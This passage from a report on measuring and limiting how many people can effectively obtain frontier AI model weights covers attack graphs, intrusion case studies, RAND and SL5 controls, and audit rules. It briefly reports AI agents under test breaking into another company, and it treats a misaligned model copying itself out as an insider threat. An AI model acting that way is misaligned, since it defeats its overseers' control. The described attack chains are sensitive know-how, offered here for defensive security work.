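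The order of events affects the ever-reachable count, so the analyst can't just merge a quarter's records into one graph. Suppose Omar could reset Dana's password only in January, and Dana could edit the approved group only in March. Omar could take over her account in January and, if nobody noticed, use it in March to edit the group. If the dates were reversed, Dana would have lost her power over the group before Omar could take over her account, and he would have no route. A merged graph shows the same path in both cases. The search must therefore follow edges in date order, and the analyst has to assume how long a stolen login stays useful. Weekly snapshots would also miss most four-hour sessions, so the analyst needs the logs of who switched the role on.

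Parisel proposed rating machine identities whose permissions keep changing by their permission envelope, which combines all the permissions in an identity's recurring cycle. In one example, a service account can only read data today but has repeatedly moved between the roles of Reader, Contributor and Owner. A snapshot would show it as a Reader, but Parisel would rate it as an Owner because its envelope includes that role. At an AI developer, an account that tests new models might gain access to the weight store before each release and lose it afterwards. A count based on a snapshot would leave out this account on most days, but a count based on permission envelopes would include it.

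Parisel tested the model on the real Azure data. In a group of about 1,200 machine identities, 132 had what Parisel calls a ratchet, a recurring cycle with at least one change that never reversed directly. For example, an account might go straight from Reader to Owner but return only through Contributor. Parisel also reports 15 ratchets in a smaller group, but these seem to be five identities counted three times, once for each time scale in the analysis.

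Parisel then checked whether a ratchet visible in 15 to 21 snapshots would also appear across many longer and shorter periods. In the larger group, 282 of 288 such predictions were right, though this total also counts some identities more than once. The method missed 19 to 29 percent of the lasting ratchets, depending on the time scale. The predictions and the answers came from the same year of data, so Parisel treats the results as an upper limit on how well the method would predict new data. Nobody checked whether any of the ratchets had caused a security problem.

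The model helps with a count of weight access mainly by highlighting machine identities that regularly regain access. It can't supply the eligible count, partly because it leaves out just-in-time access, the kind in the emergency-role example. Its edges also record changes the organization made, which an attacker may be unable to make. A thief who takes over the service account while it is a Reader can't make it an Owner just because it was one before.

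### Testing a count

The most direct test for overcounting is to try some of the routes. The company can put a harmless file in a store with the same protections as the weights and ask testers to retrieve it, using accounts set up like those of people in the count. Testers should select routes rather than pick names at random. At the 900-person developer, the scheduler is the only route for 53 people, so testing it carefully can settle more cases than testing every directory administrator. A success proves that the route works, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the tester may have lacked time or skill.

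Testers can look for undercounting by trying to reach the weights file from accounts that the count leaves out. RAND recommends similar testing at SL3 by a well-funded, elite outside team that can see the system's design and code, tests what insiders could do, and pays particular attention to the weights. If testers reach the file from an account outside the count, the analyst can add the missing rule and run the search again, which may add many other people who share that route.

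Testers can also plant routes and see whether the program finds them. Bishop Fox built some of its scenarios in pairs. In one pair, the first permission applies only to logins after the start of 2020, which is now always true, and the second only to logins before then, which can no longer be true. A sound program should report the first and ignore the second. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* offers more than 100 ready-made setups, most of them for privilege escalation. Each planted route is a real weakness, so it belongs in an isolated test account. Adding fictitious entries to the collected records is safer, but it tests only the calculation, not whether the collection program would have found the route.

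Running two independent programs on the same company shows where they disagree, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many people both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one program finds 120 people, the other finds 100, and 90 people are on both lists, for a total of 130 different people. If all 130 have a working route and the programs make mistakes independently, the estimated total is 120 × 100 / 90, or about 133, so both missed about three people. But programs whose rules come from the same published lists will miss the same routes, which makes this estimate too low. Comparing the free programs that Datadog evaluated would have revealed none of the 27 routes they all missed.

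The final report should give a range and explain what would raise or lower the count. The 900-person developer could report a best estimate of 135 people and a range of 82 to 144. The count would be 82 if the scheduler stops people from sending the weights out, and 144 if the nine storage administrators can get the encryption key. The report should also give the date of the records, the version of the rules and the routes left out, such as break-ins and the cloud provider's staff. The range covers only the doubts the analyst has identified, so it isn't a statistical margin of error.

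A count could pass all these tests and still be incomplete. Testers plant only routes they already know, a penetration team has limited time, and none of the tests is certain to find a forgotten copy of the weights. No algorithm can determine who can gain access in every possible access system, and even a complete analysis of permissions would miss an undiscovered software flaw. Successful attempts can establish a minimum number of people with access, but no test can establish a maximum.

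## Measured gaps between authorized and effective access

In the 900-person example, twelve people are on the authorized list and 135 can obtain the weights. Measuring such a gap in a real organization requires both numbers for the same resource on the same day. Published studies rarely give both, partly because the data are dangerous to share. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon wrote in *Heat-ray* (2009) that they analyzed only one organization in detail because its records amounted to a map for breaking into its machines. Most other figures come from companies that sell security software, and many count something narrower than access to a particular resource.

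### Identity snowball attacks at one organization

Dunagan and colleagues at Microsoft studied what they called identity snowball attacks. When Alice logs in to a computer, it keeps a digital ticket that lets it act on her behalf, so she doesn't have to keep retyping her password. An intruder who controls the computer can use her ticket to take over every other machine where she is an administrator. Other people have logged in to those machines, so the intruder collects their tickets too and repeats the process.

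The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 at an unnamed organization with 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups. The attack graph had about 4.5 million edges. They led from each machine to the accounts that had logged in to it, from each account to its groups, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administered. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 machines used during the period and followed the edges forward from each. From 981 of them, an intruder could take over more than 1,000 other machines.

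Dunagan and colleagues withheld exact figures above 1,000 for confidentiality. A thousand machines is only about half a percent of the organization's total. An intruder could spread widely from almost anywhere, but the study doesn't show how many starting points led to any particular machine.

The graph also ignored the times of the logins, so it could include paths that nobody could follow in the right order. To check this, the researchers assumed the best case for the defenders, in which each ticket disappeared immediately after the login and no login happened again. They followed the attack from 100 random machines. In the median case, an intruder could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

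Heat-ray, the program that gave the paper its name, then proposed changes to the permissions. The researchers accepted the changes they judged would not stop people from doing their jobs. At the start, 981 of 1,000 sampled machines gave an intruder a way to reach more than 1,000 others. The first round of 78 changes cut that number to 453, and after ten rounds it was 41. Nine of the first 78 changes took administrator rights away from very large groups, some with thousands of accounts. The other 69 changed automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account and left its ticket on each of them.

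Dunagan and colleagues compared this with simpler rules that don't consider whole paths:

| Changes to the graph | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that lead to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Remove the administrator rights of 167 large or powerful groups | 503 |
| Let each powerful account log in to only one machine | 776 |
| Both of these rules | 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

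Together, the two simple rules protect 741 starting machines, 58 more than the sum of what they protect separately (478 and 205). Some machines had routes of both kinds, so they are protected only when both rules apply, like the engineers in the 900-person example who could use either the pipeline or the scheduler. Part of the difference may be chance, since the researchers drew new samples during the study.

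The reductions are calculations on a graph with some edges deleted. Administrators removed some of the permissions, which confirmed that the corresponding edges had existed, but nobody attacked the network before and after to measure the change.

Heat-ray measured blast radius without an authorized list to compare it with, so it can't show a gap like the one between 12 and 135. Dunagan and colleagues deliberately chose no target, because they thought a large organization couldn't accept losing thousands of ordinary desktops any more than losing a few valuable servers.

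### SpecterOps' exposure figures

SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Data Sheet* (2025) reports that, on average, more than 70 percent of the users in a domain have at least one attack path to "Tier Zero". A domain is a network that a company manages through Microsoft's Active Directory. Tier Zero is SpecterOps' term for the accounts and systems that control everything else in the network, including the domain administrators, who have full control of the domain. A later version of the leaflet, *BloodHound Enterprise* (2025), repeats the figure.

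That is the exposure measure applied to real companies, but SpecterOps doesn't report in the leaflets how many domains it measured, when, or how much the domains varied. The data presumably come from its customers, who are not a random sample. Companies that buy attack-path software may have less secure networks than most, which would explain why they wanted it, or more secure ones, because they take security seriously. SpecterOps also has a commercial interest in a high number.

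An average of 70 percent may not describe a typical company either. In *State of Attack Path Management*, SpecterOps reports that it often finds Tier Zero computers with a flaw that anyone who can log in to the network could exploit, which puts exposure at 100 percent. If half of all domains had such a flaw and exposure averaged 40 percent in the rest, the overall average would be 70 percent, although few domains might be close to that figure.

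The edge rules behind the figure have changed too. BloodHound now has more than 130 kinds of edge, and recent additions cover relay attacks, in which an attacker tricks one computer into logging in and passes the login on to another. Because any user can start such an attack, one new edge can add the whole company to the count. SpecterOps also corrected false paths caused by its treatment of trust between separate networks. The relay edges would tend to raise measured exposure and the correction would tend to lower it, so averages from before and after these changes aren't strictly comparable.

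Other sources give similar figures but add little independent support, because they all probably go back to the same vendor's data. Kohler (2021) wrote in *Active Directory Attack Paths*, on SpecterOps' site, that customers who saw their first results kept asking whether it was always this bad, and answered that it was. Quest, a software company whose products work with BloodHound Enterprise, puts most companies' initial exposure between 70 and 100 percent. Cyber Defense Magazine printed the 70 percent figure in the same words as the leaflet.

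SpecterOps also reports that customers often cut their Tier Zero exposure by over 30 percent in the first 30 days, and that one eventually eliminated every path. A company that starts at 70 percent would fall to 49 percent after a 30 percent cut, or to 40 percent if SpecterOps means percentage points. Either way, the speed suggests that a few settings produce much of the exposure, as Dunagan and colleagues found in their first round.

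SpecterOps has not published the ratio of people with a path to Tier Zero to people who are supposed to administer it. The approved administrators are usually a small group, so the gap would be very large if the average is even roughly right.

### Short lists with many routes

SpecterOps comes closest to directly comparing authorized and effective access in a case involving VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed that ESXi machines connected to Active Directory gave full control to any group named "ESX Admins", no matter who had created it. These groups, where they existed, often had only a few members, all in IT. But SpecterOps found that badly set permissions at several companies gave every logged-in user a path into the group, putting the ESXi machines within reach of thousands of people.

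SpecterOps says only that "a few" people were on the list and "thousands" could join them. If, for illustration, those numbers were five and 2,000, the gap ratio would be 400. SpecterOps chose the case to make a point about attack graphs and doesn't say how many companies it checked, so the case shows that an effective count can be hundreds of times the length of the list, but not how often this happens.

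SpecterOps' consultants also break into companies at their request, and two of their accounts describe routes that an AI developer might overlook. In the first, a company had deliberately kept its cloud backup service separate from Active Directory. The service had its own passwords and required a second proof of identity at login, and a group called "Storage and Backup Engineers" managed it. The consultants started with an ordinary employee's account:

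1. They used a badly configured certificate template, open to every user in the domain, to get a certificate in the name of someone who administered the software that manages the company's computers.
2. As that administrator, they ran a program on a backup engineer's workstation.
3. They copied the login session from the engineer's browser, which had already passed the second identity check, and took full control of the backups.

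SpecterOps doesn't give an effective count here, but every user in the domain could take the first step, and each step made the next possible. A complete attack graph would therefore have included all of them, while the authorized list contained only the backup engineers. If an AI developer kept copies of its weights in such a service, a review of the service's own accounts would miss nearly everyone who could reach the weights.

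In the second case, a company's code-hosting service could take on a role in the company's Amazon cloud to run automated jobs. The consultants had taken over a developer's account that could not change the main version of the code but could create a separate branch, and the cloud accepted jobs from any branch. They edited the job's instructions in a new branch and obtained a role powerful enough to reach the account that controls the company's whole cloud.

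In the 900-person example, requiring a second engineer to approve changes to the pipeline took 40 people off the list of those who could act alone. If the rule had covered only the main branch, and the pipeline had also run code from other branches, all 40 would have kept their access. An analyst who saw the approval setting and removed their edges would have reported 95 people instead of the correct 135.

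### Excess permissions are a different measure

Surveys of cloud security mostly count permissions that are too broad or that nobody uses. Neither number measures how many people can reach a resource through a chain of other identities. Suppose a researcher on the "weight readers" list hasn't opened the weights for a year. Her permission is unused, but she is in both the authorized count and the effective count, so she adds nothing to the gap. Dana is part of the gap, but a search for unused permissions would miss her because she edits groups every day as part of her job.

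Unused permissions can also create attack paths. SpecterOps has found companies where every employee was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the employees never used the privilege, but an intruder who took over one account used it within moments to collect other people's logins. Removing the unused permission would also have removed many attack paths.

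The largest recent surveys come from Datadog, which sells software for monitoring and securing cloud systems. Datadog (2024) and Datadog (2025) both drew on data from thousands of organizations:

| Year | What Datadog counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Amazon virtual machines with sensitive permissions | more than 18% |
| 2024 | Google Cloud virtual machines with sensitive permissions | 33% |
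| 2024 | Connections to outside suppliers with risky permissions | 10% |
| 2025 | Amazon user accounts with an access key over a year old | 59% |
| 2025 | Google Cloud service accounts with a key over a year old | 55% |
| 2025 | Microsoft Entra applications with a key over a year old | 40% |

Whoever controls a virtual machine can use its permissions, so each machine in the first two rows probably has at least one outgoing edge in an attack graph. To count the people with effective access, an analyst would also need to know where the edges lead and who controls the machines. The supplier figure is more worrying, because Datadog defines a risky connection as one that lets the supplier read all the data in an account or take it over. If such an account held model weights, the supplier's staff would belong in the count.

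Old keys mainly raise the chance of theft. If a key never expires, a thief has more time to find it in old code or logs, and it still works when he does. Old keys can also add people to the insider count if former employees or members of other teams kept copies, but the survey doesn't show how often this happens.

Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reports that about half of Amazon virtual machines enforced a setting that makes their credentials harder to steal. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) highlights new long-lived keys for AI services such as Amazon Bedrock and Gemini. These keys normally let a program query a model, so stealing one would not usually give the thief a copy of the model's weights.

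Some surveys use a measure that makes almost any large organization look bad. NHI Mgmt Group's *Cloud security in 2025* summarizes a report by the security company Orca, which found that 93 percent of organizations had at least one service account with too many permissions. If only 1 percent of service accounts had this problem, independently of one another, an organization with 265 service accounts would still have a 93 percent chance of having at least one with too many permissions. The finding is therefore compatible with the problem being either common or rare among service accounts.

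Orca also found that in 40 percent of organizations, at least one automated process had a setting that lets software approve code changes. If that setting applied to the pipeline, an engineer might be able to get her own change approved without a colleague, despite the two-person rule. The survey doesn't show whether these processes handled anything important.

Evidence on the number of machine identities is even weaker. SpecterOps cites industry estimates of about 20 for every person, possibly rising to 40 as companies give identities to AI agents, but these are not measurements of a defined group of companies. At 20 per person, the 900-person developer in the example would have 18,000 machine identities. Only five of them can reach the weights, so the total mainly indicates how many identities an analyst has to check.

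Independent researchers have published real counts, but for few organizations. Parisel's data on machine identities came from one organization. Kazdagli and colleagues traced chains of permissions at 14, but their ransomware result shows only that nearly all had at least one user who could carry out the attack, which doesn't show how large the gap is between authorized and effective access.

### What is public about AI developers

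No frontier developer appears to have published a count of how many people can actually obtain its weights. Press reports describe how some of them control access to code and information, but these reports support different conclusions.

In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described "information tenting" at OpenAI, under which only employees formally "read in" to a project could work on it or discuss it. Even senior staff could not see into one another's projects. OpenAI developed some sensitive models in isolated, offline environments and controlled entry to some areas with fingerprint scans. The company said it was not responding to any particular breach.

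OpenAI's tenting limits each project to employees who have been read in, which should shorten each project's authorized list. How much it lowers the effective count depends on who maintains those lists and runs the systems behind them. If Dana can still edit the group for a tented project, she can add herself to it. A truly offline environment would lower the effective count more, because it would cut off many of the routes to the weights that start elsewhere in the company.

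In a Reuters investigation that NDTV published in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said that it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Some employees had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

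OpenAI disputed parts of this account. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Complaints about earlier years may therefore not describe the company now.

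Even if every complaint was accurate, the complaints would not show that anyone had a route to the weights. A person gets a route by being able to change code that runs under an identity with access to the weight store, not by being able to read code. For the same reason, OpenAI's assurance that the repository contains no weights doesn't rule out a route. The pipeline in the 900-person example contains no weights, but 60 engineers can use it to obtain them. An outsider would need to know who can change which code, whether someone else must approve the change, and which identity then runs it.

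NDTV also reports several intrusions. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there they reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said in October that it had got into Anthropic's systems and read Slack channels in which employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included business contacts and basic user account records. Neither report mentions access to weights, and although a break-in shows that one route existed, it doesn't show how many people could have used it.

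### Whether the gap is likely to be larger at an AI developer

No count is available from any developer, so any comparison of their gaps with those at other organizations has to be inferred from how these companies work.

Research probably widens the gap between authorized and effective access, because many employees of an AI developer need to run their own code on machines that have the weights in memory. Few bank employees need to run their own programs on the system that stores customers' accounts. In the 900-person example, 113 of the 123 unlisted people have access because they write code or submit jobs. A developer could remove most of the gap by letting researchers use the weights only through restricted interfaces, as RAND recommends.

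Rapid change would have a similar effect. Developers constantly produce new checkpoints, hire quickly and move people between projects. Dunagan and colleagues found that administrators who moved to different servers sometimes kept their privileges on the old ones, and this should happen more often where people move more often. AI agents add more identities, and a developer can't assume that an agent will use its permissions only for its assigned task. In the summer of 2026, according to NDTV, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

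SpecterOps attributes many attack paths to successive generations of administrators, mergers, and connections between old and new systems. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies and have had less time to accumulate these than a century-old manufacturer, though Google and Microsoft have had decades.

A company that runs mostly on cloud systems can still have this problem. When SpecterOps first mapped Microsoft's cloud directory, it often found few interesting paths. It then added edges for accounts that exist both in the cloud and in Active Directory, and found paths to the most powerful roles at companies that had seemed to have none. In a 2024 analysis, it found that all the environments it examined linked some privileged roles this way, and 70 percent linked the most powerful ones. A young developer would benefit from being new only if it had avoided such links.

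The size of the weights should narrow the gap. Under a limit on outgoing data like the one RAND proposes, some paths that would let an intruder steal a company's passwords wouldn't let them steal its weights. Ordinary companies seldom have valuable secrets this large, so the surveys of their networks don't take size into account.

The most important difference may be whether the weight store relies on the company's ordinary login system. If it does, anyone who can reach the company directory's most powerful accounts can add themselves to the group approved to access the weights. At SpecterOps' average of 70 percent, that would be at least 630 people at a 900-person developer with twelve on its approved list, a gap ratio of at least 52.5, unless limits on outgoing data stopped them. This is not an estimate for any real company, because nobody outside these developers knows whether their directories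 resemble those of SpecterOps' customers.

A developer can avoid this dependence by giving the weight store its own login system and having approved readers work from computers that the company's ordinary administrators don't control. Without such computers, an intruder could take over a session after the legitimate user has logged in, as SpecterOps' consultants did with the backup service.

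## Proposed limits on access to weights

The 900-person developer in the earlier example has twelve people on its authorized list and 135 who could obtain the weights. If a regulator told it to give no more than 20 people access, it could reply that it already complied, and it would be right if the rule covered only the list. Proposals to limit access restrict one or more of four things:

- A limit on approvals restricts which people, or how many, may be on the authorized list.
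- A limit on effective access restricts how many people could obtain a copy by any route, alone or with accomplices.
- A limit on copies restricts how many weight stores exist and who may create more.
- A limit on interfaces restricts what people can do with the weights, for example by stopping them from taking large amounts of data away.

No public proposal appears to set a maximum effective count, although several would lower it.

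### The dispute over numbers

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access a company's model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts this number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

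The case for a very short list is that every approved person is a potential recruit. RAND points out that a spy agency doesn't have to tell an employee whom he is helping. If he thinks his company is too secretive, the recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness. Capable states can also train people before they apply for a job. Screening doesn't reliably catch such people. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. A company that can't tell who is disloyal can still reduce the risk by approving fewer people. On Nevo's illustrative assumption that each person has a 98 percent chance of not leaking the weights, cutting the number who could leak them from 100 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one leak from 87 to 33 percent.

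The same arithmetic weakens the claim that a short list would be enough. Such a list would still leave a one-in-three chance of losing the weights, and getting the risk below 5 percent would mean giving access to only two people. The experts also considered only authorized access, so their numbers leave out people who could obtain the weights without being on the list.

The first objection to these limits is that they may not be feasible. According to RAND, many existing work practices give people full access to the weights, including the use of popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside. A company that cut its access list to 20 people would have to rebuild those tools or stop much of the work. Whether the cut is justified depends on how much harm it would do, and at the higher security levels RAND's experts disagreed most about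 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. The cut may also be unnecessary if approved people can use the weights without being able to take a copy.

RAND's figures for SL3, the level meant to stop insiders and criminal groups, fall between the two positions. SL3 would let up to 100 people run any code they like on the weights, with limits on their output. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies, which is the only figure near the low tens. In total, up to 100 people would have some form of access if the smaller groups are part of the largest, or up to 170 if nobody belongs to more than one group.

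These figures are rough. RAND's description of output quotas gives 50 accounts as an example limit, half the number of people it allows elsewhere, and RAND says that its benchmarks are not a standard. The caps also leave out some people with effective access. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the staff, whichever is larger, which is 45 people at the 900-person developer. Some of them would probably run the systems that enforce the caps, and an administrator who can change those systems may be able to copy the weights without belonging to any of the three groups.

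The caps are one part of a longer list of restrictions:

| RAND's proposal | Security level | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100, 50 and 20 people with the three kinds of access | SL3 | Approvals |
| A few central weight stores, with several people approving each new copy, including a senior executive | SL3 | Copies |
| Work with the weights only through certified functions, with limited output or on an isolated network | SL3 | Interfaces |
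| Total output of no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, enforced by hardware | SL4 | Interfaces |
| No person or pair can physically reach the machines without further approval | SL4 | Effective access |
| Sealed devices that run the model but cannot output its weights | SL5 | Interfaces and effective access |

The closest RAND comes to a limit on effective access is a rule that stealing weights by physical entry must take at least three people working together. The rule sets no maximum on the number of people with effective access.

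### Interfaces that make copying hard

In this dispute, RAND argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off between security and productivity. At SL3, even approved people cannot read the files directly and must work in one of three ways.

The first kind of access is through functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers, for instance, use a function that takes text and returns text. To fine-tune a model, a researcher could use one function that runs inputs through it and another that sends corrections back through its layers, without seeing the weights. Certification requires checking both that a function doesn't copy the weights and that its outputs don't reveal them. For example, an engineer who can choose the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, could use the scores to work out the weights.

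The second proposal is the output limit described earlier, which lets researchers run any code but take out only a little data. If they share an allowance of 1 percent of the model's size per year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model, removing a 250-gigabyte compressed copy would take 25 years. It would take just as long with 100 people as with five, so the number of people with access matters much less.

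The third is a closed room with computers that have no outside connections. Guards check that no storage device enters or leaves, but researchers can do what they like with the weights inside, so this option allows the most flexible research. It costs more than the other two, is harder to expand, and depends on the guards finding every device.

Interface limits also affect people who aren't on the approved list. Someone who can add herself to the approved group gets only the access its members have. If they can't copy the weights, neither can she, nor can the help-desk worker who can reset her password. Shortening the list doesn't stop her from adding herself. Interface limits don't constrain anyone who can switch them off. That could include someone who controls the company directory, even if two people have to approve the change, because both approvers may log in through that directory.

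RAND's proposal for resolving the dispute over headcount relies partly on output limits, but its experts were just as divided over those. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they wouldn't work and would seriously disrupt legitimate research.

Output limits also work only while dangerous models are large. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size. For a one-terabyte model, that part would be 100 gigabytes and would take ten years to remove at 10 gigabytes a year. If a ten-gigabyte model had dangerous capabilities, it could be removed in a year at the same rate. A limit set as a percentage of model size would shrink with the model, perhaps until it blocked researchers' ordinary results.

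The sealed devices in the table would restrict access the most, because no group of employees could make them release the weights. If the devices worked as intended and held every copy, the effective count would be zero, and the argument about the low tens would hardly matter. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and it expected that some models would need training on an isolated network before they could be loaded into a sealed device.

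### Approvals and reviews in the 2026 standards

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns SL3 into a standardized framework of 262 controls. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and a company should be able to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. They are adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which doesn't specify numbers of users or review intervals, so any fixed number has to come from whoever adapts it.

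*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same catalogue for the highest security level. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't mean that either company endorses the draft.

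The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, and the people at the top level are custodians of the weights. At least two authorized people, including at least one custodian, must approve any operation on the weights. Machines with a network path to the weights sit in hardened areas called Red Zones. Custodians may enter these without an escort, but anyone else, including suppliers' staff, needs a custodian beside them throughout the visit. At least two authorized people must be present at all times.

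Companies would review the sensitivity of each job every year and whenever its duties change. They would screen people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 was stricter, with extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. However, Thiergart and colleagues add intensive monitoring of custodians between screenings.

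The draft's rules on access and personnel restrict who may have access and how many custodians must act together, but they set no maximum number of custodians. A developer with 15 and a developer with 500 could both comply, provided they vetted everyone properly. The cost of vetting and monitoring each custodian would presumably keep the number down.

Its limits on interfaces are much tighter. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave. At the 900-person developer, these rules would stop the 85 people who can submit jobs from running whatever code they like on the weights.

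The draft also restricts how copies of the weights can move. Each enclave has to be in a single building, with no direct network link to any other enclave. Staff would have to carry a full copy between enclaves on encrypted storage. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

They also describe a weakness that no list of approved operations fully removes. An attacker may be able to extract protected data by combining several operations that are each harmless alone, and current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The problem with a function that returns one weight at a time is a specific case of this weakness.

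A cap on people also does nothing about AI systems that act on their own. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and leave measures specific to this threat to later versions. A hardware limit on output would slow such a model as much as it would slow a human thief, which is another reason to prefer interface limits.

Much of the draft depends on vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to find agents of a major state. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an update from June, contains 43 controls. The task force is now developing two options for vetting the most sensitive staff: a formal partnership in which the government investigates them, and a framework that companies can run themselves. It considers the first more reliable, but the government would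 have to agree and might need new legal powers.

### Who counts as authorized at Anthropic

AI companies have published security commitments, usually in policies that match safeguards to a model's capabilities. In 2024 RAND observed that these policies often defined security by the attackers a company should be able to stop, and had not yet set out concrete measures. Such a policy depends heavily on which people it counts as attackers.

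Under the ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers but excluded "sophisticated" insiders. The version in force at the time defined these as insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

In a public exchange about the policy, a critic pointed out that Anthropic's models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Executives and managers there can get to the machines, so under a literal reading of the policy they were "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic had not promised to stop. An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and he couldn't explain why the policy was worded differently. On his reading, Anthropic had promised to stop attacks by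 data-center staff without that authorization.

The employee's reading excludes fewer people, which makes the promise broader and harder to keep. The critic argued Anthropic was probably breaking the promise, because hundreds, or at least tens, of people at its suppliers had the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. The employee thought Anthropic was keeping it, but said he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its suppliers' security.

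Neither reading settles whether someone with physical access to a server can obtain the weights. Another participant noted that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that a fairly skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could still extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues offer some support for this view, reporting that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. An analyst who can't resolve the question should report the effective count both with and without the people who have physical access.

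OpenAI's "information tenting", which admits only named employees to each project, is more clearly a limit on approvals. Anthropic's clause defines the scope of a security promise rather than limiting anyone's access, and that scope differs with each reading of the clause.

If some outside evaluators need the weights themselves, a cap on the number of people with access would also have to specify whether those evaluators count toward it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. According to RUSI, the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

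### The order against foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted access by nationality. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would need a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on June 30 after two weeks of negotiations.

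According to RUSI, the government cited national security, and the two sides disagreed about the severity of a flaw in the models' safeguards. The order covered access to the models in general, so it applied to a foreign customer who could only send questions to Fable 5 as well as to a foreign engineer with access to the weights.

It limited approvals by excluding a category of people, but it set no maximum number. A company could replace every foreign employee with an American and have as many people with access as before. Citizenship also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Montes worked for US intelligence, and Robert Hanssen, another of RAND's examples, spied from inside the FBI.

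Applying such a rule to weights would also require an effective count. Suppose a third of the people on every route at the 900-person developer are foreign nationals, including four of the twelve people on the authorized list and 45 of the 135 who could obtain a copy. If the company removed the four from the list, all 45 could still obtain a copy, because the four can also submit jobs. The storage system would not detect this, because it identifies those jobs only by the training identity, which does not indicate anyone's nationality.

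Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models altogether, The Information reported, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. A week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum instead directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, and listed help with vetting staff as one option. Homeland Security Newswire recommends building on this with a published framework that assesses foreign employees by the risk of their access. Such a framework would still miss Dana, whatever her nationality, unless her employer knew she could reach the weights.

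## Verifying a limit on weight access

Suppose a regulator limits access to a frontier model's weights to 25 people and sends an auditor to the 900-person developer. The developer complies if the auditor counts the 12 people on its authorized list, but not if she uses its effective count of 135. To judge compliance, she needs a more exact rule than "25 people with access" and records that the developer hasn't selected for her.

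### Applying a cap of 25 people

Suppose the developer then makes two repairs. It requires a second engineer to approve every pipeline change, and it stops the scheduler from letting the weights out. Whether it now passes depends on whether the cap covers people who need an accomplice:

| What the cap limits | Before the repairs | After both repairs |
|---|---|---|
| People on the authorized list | 12 (passes) | 12 (passes) |
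| People who can obtain the weights alone | 135 (fails) | 22 (passes) |
| People in a minimal coalition of at most two | 135 (fails) | 82 (fails) |

After the repairs, the last row still includes the 60 pipeline engineers, who can form 1,770 pairs. A regulator worried mainly about a single angry employee could accept the count of 22. The count of 82 is more useful against an intelligence service, which may recruit several people at once. The rule therefore has to state a coalition size.

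The limit also has to specify the edge rules. Without the rules for running code under another identity, the count is 22 before the developer has repaired anything. A regulator who received only the number couldn't tell whether the developer had closed two routes or used a program with fewer rules.

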